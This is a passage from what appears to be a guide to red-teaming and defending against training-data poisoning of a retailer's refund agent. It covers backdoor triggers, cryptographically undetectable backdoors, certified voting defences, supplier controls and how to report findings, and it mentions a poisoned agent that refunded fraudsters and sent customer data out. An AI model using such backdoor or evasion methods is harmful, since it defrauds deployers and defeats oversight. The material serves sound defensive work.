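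Each grade should come with the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the hours spent. A complete entry for the retailer, with invented numbers, might read: "Prompted, with data only. The defenders named all three altered deliveries. They flagged 41 of the 300 altered conversations and 620 of the 29,700 unaltered ones, and spent 38 hours." The rates belong next to the grade because defenders can identify the right deliveries and still miss most of the poison. In this example they missed 86% of the altered conversations, so deleting only what they flagged would leave 259 in the data.

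The entry should also name the planted behaviour, because the same team may well be graded "routine" for replies in Finnish and "missed" for undeserved refunds, and an average of the two grades would be meaningless.

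## What proofs guarantee and what they rule out

A blind exercise measures only how well the retailer's defenders find the red team's own poison. A mathematical proof can cover every attacker who fits its assumptions. Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, and machine-learning researchers have proved that some training methods tolerate a limited amount of poison.

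### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. How the company must hide the backdoor depends on what the bank can examine.

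Suppose the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. The company can then use digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It builds a signature checker into the model, and the checker treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary applications fail the check and get the honest model's answer. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides that answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. The proof covers any classifier (a model that picks one of a fixed set of answers) and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions).

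Someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide. Another of their constructions survives inspection even by someone who has both the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the method's random numbers, which set the weights of the model's first layer. It draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, which looks random to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of everything the first layer computes, and so reverses the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If somebody finds an efficient way to solve those problems, the guarantee no longer holds.

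This stronger result is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and one of the proofs rests on a different assumption, that a faint pattern in a few of many variables is hard to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power gives the inspector almost no advantage. But the first layer has to be a random matrix that training never changes, which ordinary language models don't have. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is weaker than it looks, because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

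Given these results, an assessor could fairly write this about the retailer's base model, which an outside developer trained: "We cannot certify that the base model has no backdoor. This limit is proven for tests that only query a model, but for inspection of the weights it is proven only for simpler networks." Scanning is still useful, because a real attacker may well use a cruder backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it first, depending on the mathematical properties of the correct answers.

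### What changes when the attacker controls only data

In all these constructions the attacker trains the model. An administrator at supplier A can't add a signature checker or choose the retailer's random numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that supplier A could plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data probably couldn't create one, because spectral methods can detect such data. Those methods have since missed some poisoned data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reviews earlier poisoning attacks and finds none with a formal guarantee against every efficient detector.

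Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoned data can hide. The proof concerns the trigger rule, which determines whether an input sets off the backdoor. If the rule covers any message in a certain style, for example, the attacker can write a new trigger whenever the defender blocks an old one. Attackers would like a rule that works like a signature, which they can use freely and nobody else can work out. Kaneko's argument that poisoned data can't install such a rule has four steps:

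1. The attacker supplies examples labelled according to the rule, with bad behaviour after triggers and normal behaviour after everything else.
2. If the attack works, the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs. The training run has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender who has as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too.
4. So if a rule is too hard for any defender to learn, training can't install it in the first place.

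Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply every number by a secret weight, add up the results and look at the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists under this rule. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

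The retailer would struggle to use this result before an attack because it would need examples of triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko got them by running PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion tool, on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings of text, but mostly failed when ten strings had to appear together. Kaneko also gave the search the planted response, which a real defender may not know. The result would be easier to use after a fraud, because the retailer's logs might contain enough triggers to reconstruct the rule.

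The proof also doesn't settle whether a defender could detect that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the attacker's secret enters the data only through the labels, so it doesn't cover an administrator who edits both sides of a conversation and could tailor the customer's words to the secret as well.

Attackers who control only data have other advantages. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that for some simple models, a fixed number of poisoned samples can plant a backdoor however much clean data surrounds them, which fits the experiments on language models. It also proves that some learning problems can't be backdoored because the model has no spare capacity to memorise an irrelevant rule, but a large language model probably has plenty of spare capacity.

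Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can find poison in a dataset without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat. The dataset alone can't show that this was an attack, because hats could have been common in cat pictures anyway. The retailer does have knowledge from outside the dataset that it can use, namely its refund policy.

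The assessor can therefore write about supplier A: "We know of no proof that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor that every efficient test would miss, but we also have no proof that our tests would find a backdoor planted this way."

### A guarantee from a vote

A defence can come with a proof even if nobody can detect the poison. Suppose the retailer trains a separate classifier only to approve or refuse refund requests. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence that would split the training data into parts that don't overlap, train one classifier on each part, and take a vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so inserting or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

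In the worst case, a changed vote moves from the winner to the loser and narrows the gap by two. With *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the other answer, the number of insertions and removals that can't change the result is

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The retailer fixes the tie rule in advance, and *t* is 0 if a tie goes to the current winner and 1 if it goes to the other answer.

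Suppose 50 classifiers vote 38 to 12 to refuse a refund. Thirteen changes could at worst produce a tie at 25 each, so the guarantee covers 13 changes if ties go to "refuse" and 12 if they go to "approve". Levine and Feizi count an altered example as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part of the data. Either guarantee therefore covers only six altered conversations.

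The guarantee also covers backdoors, if the retailer counts the votes on the request that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison. The retailer doesn't have to know the trigger, because it can count the votes on every request as it arrives and send close results to a person. But a wide margin on ordinary test questions doesn't guarantee the model's answers to the same questions with a trigger added.

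An assessor could write that, on this request, no set of 12 insertions or removals in the training data could have changed the refusal. Unlike a detector's score, this guarantee covers poison that nobody has tested. But it covers only whether the answer would have changed, not whether it was correct. It also requires training to be exactly repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed seeds. If the 50 classifiers that vote on the answer all start from one base model, a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once.

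### What the guarantee costs

Each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
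|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 45% | None, since most answers were wrong |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a wider gap in votes, but on the photographs it also weakened the individual classifiers so much that the guarantee shrank. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that many useful patterns occur in only a few examples, so a small part of the data may not contain them. A better design might not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, voting by parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

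Training is relatively quick because each example is used only once. The 50 photograph classifiers took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 1,000 smaller ones took about five hours. Using the classifiers takes more computation than training them, because every one has to run on every input.

The retailer's scope statement allows 200 altered conversations, which count as 400 changes. A guarantee covering that many changes would require at least 800 classifiers, even if their vote were unanimous, and each would be trained on about 50 of the 40,000 conversations.

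### One vote per supplier

The same argument works if each part holds all the data from one supplier. Suppose a client has five suppliers, trains one model on each supplier's data, and the models vote 4 to 1 on an input. A corrupt supplier controls one vote, so the worst it can do is make the result 3 to 2. No single supplier can change that answer, however many of its samples it alters, but two corrupt suppliers could reverse it.

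*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proves a more general version for many participants who train models together without sharing their data. The researchers trained 500 models on MNIST, each with 10 participants chosen at random from 1,000. With 20 malicious participants, 88% of test images were still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty because the participants were chosen at random.

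The count assumes that suppliers fail separately, so an intruder at a shared subcontractor could control two votes.

The retailer has only two sources, supplier A and its own help desk, but the tie rule still helps. It could train one refund classifier on each source and treat ties as "refuse". A refund would then need both votes, so nothing in supplier A's data could push through a refund that the help-desk classifier refuses. This would also let a corrupt supplier A block every refund, although customers would soon complain.

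There is also a theoretical case against the usual practice of pooling all the data. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that a learner can approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than half of its sources are corrupt and each source supplies enough data. Their method leaves out sources that differ from most of the others. If the learner merges the sources first, no later training method can give the same assurance. When one merged source in five is corrupt, there is in some cases a more than 5% chance that the error exceeds about 3%, however much data the sources supply. These figures describe the worst case, and the theory assumes that honest sources all supply the same kind of data, which real suppliers often don't.

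### From classifiers to generated text

Voting is harder to apply to a model that generates text. Fifty refund classifiers choose between two answers, but fifty language models may each write a different polite refusal, so each refusal gets one vote. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but the guarantee for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are fixed, and an attacker who changes the third changes the context for every later token.

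*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees: stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what a client cares about, since a harmless change of wording doesn't matter. The paper certifies validity by calculating how many votes an attacker would have to change for the harmful output to win.

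Their test on AI agents is close to the retailer's case. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on each. For the typical request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the training data to make the agents call a different tool. Counting an altered example as two changes, that rules out attacks with up to 124 altered examples, which is more than it took to plant a backdoor in the simulated shop. But the agents chose the right tool only 67% of the time (up from 40% without fine-tuning), and each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one processor ran the models in turn. Running them all in parallel would restore the speed but would take far more hardware.

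The results for longer text were much weaker. With the preference data split into 20 parts, the stability guarantee against one change covered only the first six to eight tokens of a reply on average. Against nine changes, it covered about one token or less. A retailer that wanted a guarantee would do better to put only the refund command to a vote and let a single model write the reply.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their 20-part voting system by manipulating 10% of the preference data. The attack worked up to 49% of the time on a single model and less than 6% of the time on the voting system. No guarantee covers this attack, because it made far more than ten changes, the most that 20 voters can tolerate. The assessor should report the drop as a test result, because a different attack might reverse it.

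## Which defences have evidence behind them

A poisoned conversation costs the retailer money only if someone alters it at supplier A, the retailer trains on it and releases the agent, and a fraudster uses the trigger and gets paid. A defence is useful if it prevents any of these steps at a tolerable cost, even if it never detects the poisoned data. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine safeguards because no single one is sufficient.

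The evidence for a defence falls into one of four grades:

- **Tested:** researchers planted poison and measured what the defence did to it.
- **By construction:** the effect follows from mathematics or from how software runs, as when a payment system refuses every refund above a fixed amount.
- **General practice:** security teams use it against ordinary intruders, but without measurements on poisoned training data.
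- **Contradicted:** experiments point the other way.

### Access controls at the supplier

Supplier A's main protection against a hostile administrator is separation of duties. Nobody should be able to both change a conversation and approve it, and any edit after review should send the conversation to a second person. This makes it harder for an intruder to edit finished conversations, a step the assessor gave a 30% to 80% chance. The assessor multiplied the chances of all the steps to estimate the overall risk, so halving this one halves the total.

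The same principle applies to software. In a draft outline of security controls for AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity, with access only to particular datasets. At the retailer, the account that receives supplier A's uploads shouldn't be able to access the help-desk conversations.

These controls are general practice, and nobody can say how much poisoning they prevent. But an assessor can easily check whether they work by watching supplier A's administrator try to change a finished conversation. The main drawback is the extra time reviewers need. If supplier A edits 5% of its 10,000 conversations after review, rereading those 500 at three minutes each takes 25 hours. Separation of duties won't stop an intruder who has stolen two people's accounts, or a freelancer who writes a conversation that the reviewer doesn't recognise as poisoned.

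### What to put in the supplier's contract

A contract can get the retailer information it will need later, though it can't keep an intruder out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put security requirements in their contracts and to make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. It leaves the wording to the client, so the periods below are only suggestions.

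| Term | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within 72 hours of any intrusion that might have reached training data, including at subcontractors, with updates until the investigation ends | First notices can understate a breach, as at Fireworks | A supplier can't report what it hasn't noticed |
| Original versions and edit logs, kept for two years where administrators can't alter them | Investigators can see what changed | Poison in the first saved version leaves no trace |
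| A current list of subcontractors | The supply map stays accurate | Subcontractors may use others |
| A statement of whether people or an AI agent produced each batch | A hostile web page can corrupt an agent's recordings | Freelancers may use AI without saying so |
| The right to inspect permissions and logs, and to run a joint exercise | The client can check the supplier's promises | Suppliers may behave better when they expect an inspection |

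The notice term is weaker than it looks. The three AI providers whose breaches Moore reported didn't know about them, so the same term in their contracts would have produced no notice.

The NSA and its partner agencies also want clients to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. A supplier that never looks for poison can honestly sign this, because it doesn't know of any. The agencies make a better suggestion in the same guidance, which is that data publishers should ideally show evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works. The retailer could ask supplier A whether it has ever run an internal test with planted samples and, if so, how many its reviewers caught in the last one.

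### Hashes and signatures in transit

Hashes (digital fingerprints of files) and digital signatures reveal a swap made after supplier A's own checks, for example by someone who has stolen the upload password. This protection follows from how they are designed and requires little beyond keeping the signing keys secure. If the retailer relies on an unsigned hash, it should get the hash by a different route from the file, because someone who can replace a file in a shared folder can also replace the hash beside it.

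Hashes and signatures can't show whether the data had already been tampered with when the supplier signed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that these methods check data only against its source, so they miss any change made before publication.

The NSA and its partners recommend that the supplier sign the original version of the data and that whoever later changes it sign the revision, which narrows this gap. An administrator could still alter 200 conversations but would leave a signed record of the changes. The record helps only if someone reads it, and an intruder with a stolen key would sign as the key's owner.

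Hashes are especially useful for published datasets that consist of web addresses. According to the same guidance, an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the publisher lists a hash for every item, the client can discard any content that no longer matches, including what the attacker substituted. Legitimate pages also change, so the client loses some good data. The check doesn't work on freshly crawled pages, because they have no earlier hash to compare with.

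A matching hash shows that the retailer's copy of the base model is the file the developer published. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the hash can't show that the developer produced the file as described, because nobody can repeat the training run and get an identical file.

### Quarantine, records and checks at intake

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to hold outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically and move it to internal systems only after it passes. Isolation protects the retailer's computers from malware. Quarantine protects against poison mostly through the checks that staff carry out during it, but the delay also gives a supplier time to report an intrusion. Fireworks published its fuller account 34 days after it discovered its intrusion. If the retailer held each delivery for five weeks, it would hear comparable news from supplier A before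 training on the data. The conversations would be five weeks older, which probably matters little for refunds.

A provenance record lists who wrote each conversation, who reviewed it and when anyone last changed it. It rarely reveals poisoned data, but it limits how much the retailer has to throw away. If one freelancer turns out to be hostile, the retailer can delete that person's 300 conversations and keep the other 9,700.

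The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends recording at least the source and date of public training data, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack is in their datasets. It adds that developers are likely to discover poison after training, if at all. The NSA and its partners go further and propose a signed, append-only database. The client checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborts the run and audits the data. None of this helps if supplier A enters false records in the first place, but a copy taken at delivery at least prevents anyone from changing the records later.

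When researchers tested general screening software on poisoned agent recordings, the best screen caught less than 8% of those altered directly. The retailer would probably do better with a narrower check. Supplier A could deliver an order record with each conversation, and ordinary software could then check whether every refund follows the retailer's policy. Nobody would need to know the trigger, because the check looks for undeserved refunds. It is untested, but the red team could quickly measure its true positive rate using the register of altered conversations. It would miss refunds where the policy leaves staff some discretion, and any harm that doesn't involve refunds.

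For web data, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page over time, but it doesn't test these defences. It found that about 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account, so filtering only those pages could leave most comment sections in the data. Removing every comment would be safer but would also discard useful discussions.

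### Rewriting the data

The comment study measured how rewriting by a language model affects poison. It planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the quality filters, split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Still there |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% of 257 documents |
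| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% of 310 |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% of 300 |
| The same harmful answer | The answer's content | 70.0% of 300 |
| A claim that one company is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% of 300 |

Rewriting removes strange wording but keeps meaning, so it defends better against attacks that rely on strange wording than against those that rely on meaning. An attacker who needed 100 documents with the trigger intact would have to get about 1,500 into the data before rewriting, compared with about 153 for 100 intact claims. The trigger in this test was a meaningless string of letters, and the other triggers tested survived no better. A trigger that carries meaning, such as a topic, would presumably survive more often.

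The retailer could rewrite customers' messages, but it would have to leave the refund commands unchanged because the agent has to learn their exact format. Rewriting would remove most nonsense triggers but leave the undeserved refunds in the data. The agent might then become slightly too generous to everyone, which would be easier to notice than a backdoor. This is only a guess, because the researchers measured what remained in the text and didn't train models on the rewritten documents.

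Rewriting also has drawbacks. It takes a model call for every paragraph, and it would replace real customers' slang and typing errors with tidy prose unlike what customers write. If an outside company runs the rewriting model, the retailer also gains another supplier that can change its data.

### Why a cap on one supplier's share does little

If the retailer capped each supplier at 10% of its 40,000 conversations, Supplier A could provide at most 4,000, down from 10,000. If 100 poisoned conversations are enough to plant a backdoor, a hostile administrator would have to alter one in 40 instead of one in 100. A reviewer reading a random sample would be slightly more likely to find one, but the 100 poisoned conversations would still fit easily under the cap.

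The retailer would need a cap of less than 0.25% to keep a supplier below 100 conversations. It would then need more than 100 suppliers to replace what it now buys from one. Even the 10% cap would require three suppliers, and an attacker might get into any of them. If each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 2% to 5.9%.

A cap would help more if attack success depended on the share of poisoned data. The experiments make that unlikely but don't rule it out for a customer-service agent. A cap also makes it easier to drop a suspect supplier, and it suits a client that gives each supplier's model one vote.

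Limiting how many conversations each writer can contribute makes more sense. A limit of 50 would keep a freelancer below the 100 that the backdoor in the simulated shop needed, although some other backdoors needed fewer than 25. With that limit, Supplier A would need 200 writers and would have to prevent anyone from registering more than once. The limit wouldn't restrain an administrator.

### Why more clean data is not a reliable cure

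Experiments suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean data does little to prevent a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to plant one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whether the dataset held 1,000 samples or 100,000. On the rough curve they fitted to another model's results, an attacker would need less than one extra sample if the retailer doubled its 40,000 conversations. The NSA and its partners do advise developers to add non-malicious data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples and make the model "forget" them, but only when the poisoned samples are few, and the backdoor experiments also used few.

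Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues found a backdoor that appeared only after they added 100,000 clean samples, though when the poisoned share was very low, more clean data began to weaken the backdoor.

The agencies suggest data augmentation, which means making small variations of existing samples, as one way to get the extra data. That seems risky when nobody knows which samples are poisoned. If the retailer makes three variations of every conversation, 100 poisoned conversations become 400, unless the variations destroy the trigger.

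The advice to dilute makes more sense for attacks without a trigger. If supplier A's conversations make the agent rude to everyone, thousands of polite ones directly contradict them. Samples that contradict a backdoor can also work. In one of Souly's experiments, about 100 of them cut attack success to below 30%. But to write such samples, the retailer has to know roughly what the backdoor does. When the backdoor is unknown, the evidence contradicts the advice to dilute.

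### Comparing agents trained with and without one supplier

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends training models on different datasets and looking for large differences in their output, though it accepts this may cost too much for low-risk uses. The retailer could train one agent on all 40,000 conversations and another on its own 30,000.

The usual test questions don't contain the trigger, so using them to compare agents trained with and without supplier A's data will almost certainly miss a backdoor. The comparison does show how much the data improves the agent's ordinary work. If the agent trained without it performs just as well, the retailer can stop buying from supplier A, which removes the risk from that data and saves money.

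The second agent can also help staff investigate suspected fraud. They can run past refund requests from the log through both agents and read the conversations where the agents' decisions differ. Any conversation in which a fraudster used the trigger should be among them. The decisions of two agents without a backdoor will also sometimes differ because of chance differences in training, so the retailer should first measure how often that happens.

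Better still, the retailer can keep the second agent running and pay a refund automatically only when both agree. This applies the idea of one vote per supplier to whole agents. If the two disagree on 2% of 100 daily refund requests, staff have two extra cases a day to decide. The retailer has to pay for a second training run at each update and for running both agents. A second agent doesn't protect against a backdoor in the base model, because both agents share that model.

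### Retraining, unlearning and rollback

Once the retailer knows that a delivery is bad, it can remove the delivery's direct effect by retraining from the original base model without it. But the bad behaviour may have spread to other data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how companies feed logs from their running systems back into training. If the poisoned agent served customers from June to September, the recordings from those months may contain its undeserved refunds, so the retailer has to exclude those recordings too.

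Gradient-ascent unlearning reverses ordinary training on samples that a defender has flagged, adjusting the model's weights to make those samples less likely. Thota and Nilizadeh tested it on poisoned summarisation models. It recovered 85.3% of the original behaviour on average and used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Scores on a standard measure of summary quality barely changed. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, it still recovered 78% to 82% of the original behaviour.

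Those are good results for a slanted model. But the poison made up at least 2.5% of the data and needed no trigger, so the researchers could check on any document whether the behaviour had returned to normal. A retailer that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't do that. Any behaviour left after unlearning also matters more with a backdoor. If unlearning removed 85.3% of a 97% attack success rate, about 14% would remain, and the retailer considers 10% dangerous.

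Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a known backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning on 40,000 conversations is cheap enough that the retailer should retrain. A developer whose pretraining data is poisoned might reasonably decide not to, because starting again would cost far more.

Retraining takes time, so the retailer also needs an older agent that it can put back into service at once. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that AI systems often can't return to a working state because their parts depend on each other in ways that no software tracks. An adapter, for instance, needs the base model it was trained with. The retailer should therefore save the agent, base model, standing instructions and tool definitions as one set. Storage is no obstacle, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes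 per parameter.

A base model that another company hosts is harder to preserve. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no earlier version to go back to.

An older agent is safe from a bad delivery only if it was trained before that delivery arrived. If supplier A reports in November that an intruder had been editing conversations since March, the retailer can't fall back on October's agent and needs one from before March. The retailer should keep old versions for at least as long as the contract requires supplier A to keep its logs.

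### Limits on what the agent may do

The last place to stop the fraud is between the agent's decision and the payment. Suppose the agent normally handles 100 refunds a day, and 80 of them are for $30 or less, with those 80 averaging $15. The retailer sets three limits in its payment system: a person approves anything above $30, each customer gets one automatic refund a month, and the agent can't pay out more than $2,000 a day in total.

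A fraudster with a perfect trigger now gets at most $30 per account each month. Honest automatic refunds come to about $1,200 a day, so fraud can take about $800 a day before honest customers start to wait for their money and somebody asks why. Twenty approvals a day at two minutes each take only 40 minutes of staff time.

These ceilings apply whether or not anyone detects the backdoor. The payment system has to enforce them, because a poisoned agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Some risk remains, because a patient fraudster with many accounts could stay under the ceilings for months.

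Human approval is less certain, because a tired employee may approve everything. The employee should see the order record and not just the agent's summary, which a poisoned agent could falsify. The retailer can measure how well this control works by adding a few requests that should be refused to the queue and counting how many are approved.

Outbound restrictions work similarly. In the simulated shop, the poisoned agent sent customers' data to an outside server. If the network lets the retailer's agent contact only the order database and the payment system, that request fails, whatever triggered it. The agent still has to be able to use the chat, so it could reveal one customer's address to another there. To prevent that, the order database should return only the logged-in customer's records.

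### How official advice compares with the evidence

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on the voluntary UK code, keeps nearly the same wording. Both documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They require limiting an AI system to the permissions it needs, but only recommend being able to restore a known good state. Neither includes test results for its controls, and ETSI accepts that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls in place.

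The US equivalent isn't finished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. (The name follows a September 2026 executive order that directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) On October 20, 2026, the project's page had only a concept paper and the draft outline from January. That outline covers predictive models, such as those that forecast which machine will fail next. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI and for agents, which would suit the retailer better, and intends to finish the series in 2027. Until then, the retailer can use the general catalogue, which already has controls for provenance, integrity and who can make changes.

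A steady performance chart is no evidence that the training data is clean, because a backdoored agent's ordinary scores may not change at all. Guidance from the NSA and its partners could therefore mislead a client worried about backdoors. It suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from drift (a gradual change in its inputs), while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. That makes sense for attacks that damage accuracy. For a backdoored agent, it would be better to monitor refunds per account.

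The table grades the main official recommendations against the threat of a backdoor planted through supplier A.

| Recommendation | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can change data | NSA, ETSI, NIST draft | General practice |
| Require suppliers to report incidents | Australian Cyber Security Centre | General practice |
| Check hashes and signatures | NSA, Australian Cyber Security Centre | By construction, for changes after signing only |
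| Quarantine outside data | Australian Cyber Security Centre | General practice |
| Record where data came from | NSA, ETSI, UK government | General practice; helps with the clean-up |
| Filter out suspicious samples | NSA, Australian Cyber Security Centre | Tested; general screens did poorly on agent recordings |
| Add more clean data | NSA | Contradicted, for unknown backdoors |
| Combine several models' answers | NSA | By construction and tested, if each model has separate data |
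| Keep a known good state | ETSI, UK government | By construction, if it predates the poison |
| Monitor behaviour in use | NSA, ETSI | Tested; monitors rarely stopped poisoned agents |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | ETSI, UK government | By construction, within the limits that other software enforces |

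## Writing the findings and recommendations for the client

The retailer's executives may spend ten minutes on the red team's report, while its engineers may use it for months, so each finding has to be short but exact enough for the engineers to repeat the test. The European Central Bank (ECB) has detailed rules for reporting simulated attacks on banks, and most of these rules also suit a test of training data.

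### What belongs in a finding

A finding opens with a one-sentence claim about what an attacker could do. It then gives the level of demonstration, from 1 (somebody has done it in the literature) to 5 (it works in a copy of the product), because "could" can mean either.

The conditions are who the attacker was, how many samples the testers altered and which version of the model they tested. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires testers to disclose any "leg-up", meaning help from the client that let them continue when they were stuck. In an assumed-compromise test, the biggest leg-up is the premise that the attacker already controls the supplier's data, so testers should state this in the finding before giving any numbers.

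The ECB also wants to know how skilled the attacker had to be. It gives the example of a test that imitates a hostile state when an intermediate hacker with ready-made tools would have been enough. The retailer's testers play an administrator at supplier A, but if 100 altered conversations are enough, they should state in the finding that a single freelancer could have written them.

The report should give the measured result with an interval, the number of training runs and the figures for the matched clean runs. It should also include failures, since the ECB requires testers to list unsuccessful attack paths. If the attack fails in one run out of three, omitting that run would make the attack look more reliable than it is.

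The finding should explain the basis for its estimate of how likely a compromise is, because that estimate is a judgement. The assessor put the chance of a compromise by an outsider at supplier A at 0.0015% to 1.6% a year, based on breaches at other companies and guesses about motive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and mentions 2025 research that found several victims. The Centre names no victims and gives no rate, so its statement is a reason to put the likelihood above zero but doesn't narrow the range.

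The last part lists what the testers didn't test. It names specific gaps, such as "We did not test the base model", because a general caveat like "no test can be exhaustive" doesn't help the client. The ECB asks testers to estimate the impact an attack would have had without the limits of the test. That estimate is useful, but the report should keep it separate from the measured results.

### Rating severity when nobody has measured likelihood

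Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, labels scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as high and anything above that as critical. *Remediate Penetration Test Findings*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes CVSS as a simple way to decide what to fix first.

A single score lets an executive with forty findings sort them quickly and compare a problem with training data to an unpatched server. It also forces the assessor to commit to one overall judgment. If each finding has four separate ratings, a client that doesn't want to spend money can point to the lowest.

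A CVSS score can hide missing evidence. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the association that maintains the system, the base score measures severity, not risk. Assessors can add information about current threats and the client's own systems, but if they leave those fields blank, the calculator fills in default values and still produces a complete score. If a score uses only the base metrics, the report should label it "CVSS-B".

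The problem is worse for firms that multiply impact by likelihood. Suppose a firm scores each from 1 to 5 and gives the retailer's finding 5 for impact. Because the likelihood estimate spans a factor of a thousand, one assessor might give it 1 for likelihood and another 3, so the finding would score 5 or 15 on the same evidence.

Separate ratings keep the guess away from the measurements:

| Rating | Question | Evidence at the retailer |
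|---|---|---|
| Impact | What would a successful attack cost? | The finance team's estimate |
| Ease | What access, knowledge and number of samples does it take? | The attacker in the scope statement and the smallest dose that worked |
| Detectability | Would the client notice in time? | The blind exercise |
| Confidence | How strong is the evidence for the other ratings? | The level of demonstration and the number of training runs |

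The ECB also favours several factors over a CVSS score alone, including how close the weakness is to a critical system and what further compromise it could lead to.

Separate ratings seem better for each finding, with one priority label added for sorting. The label should be conditional, such as "high if supplier A is compromised". The assessor shouldn't enter "medium" for likelihood just to fill in the form.

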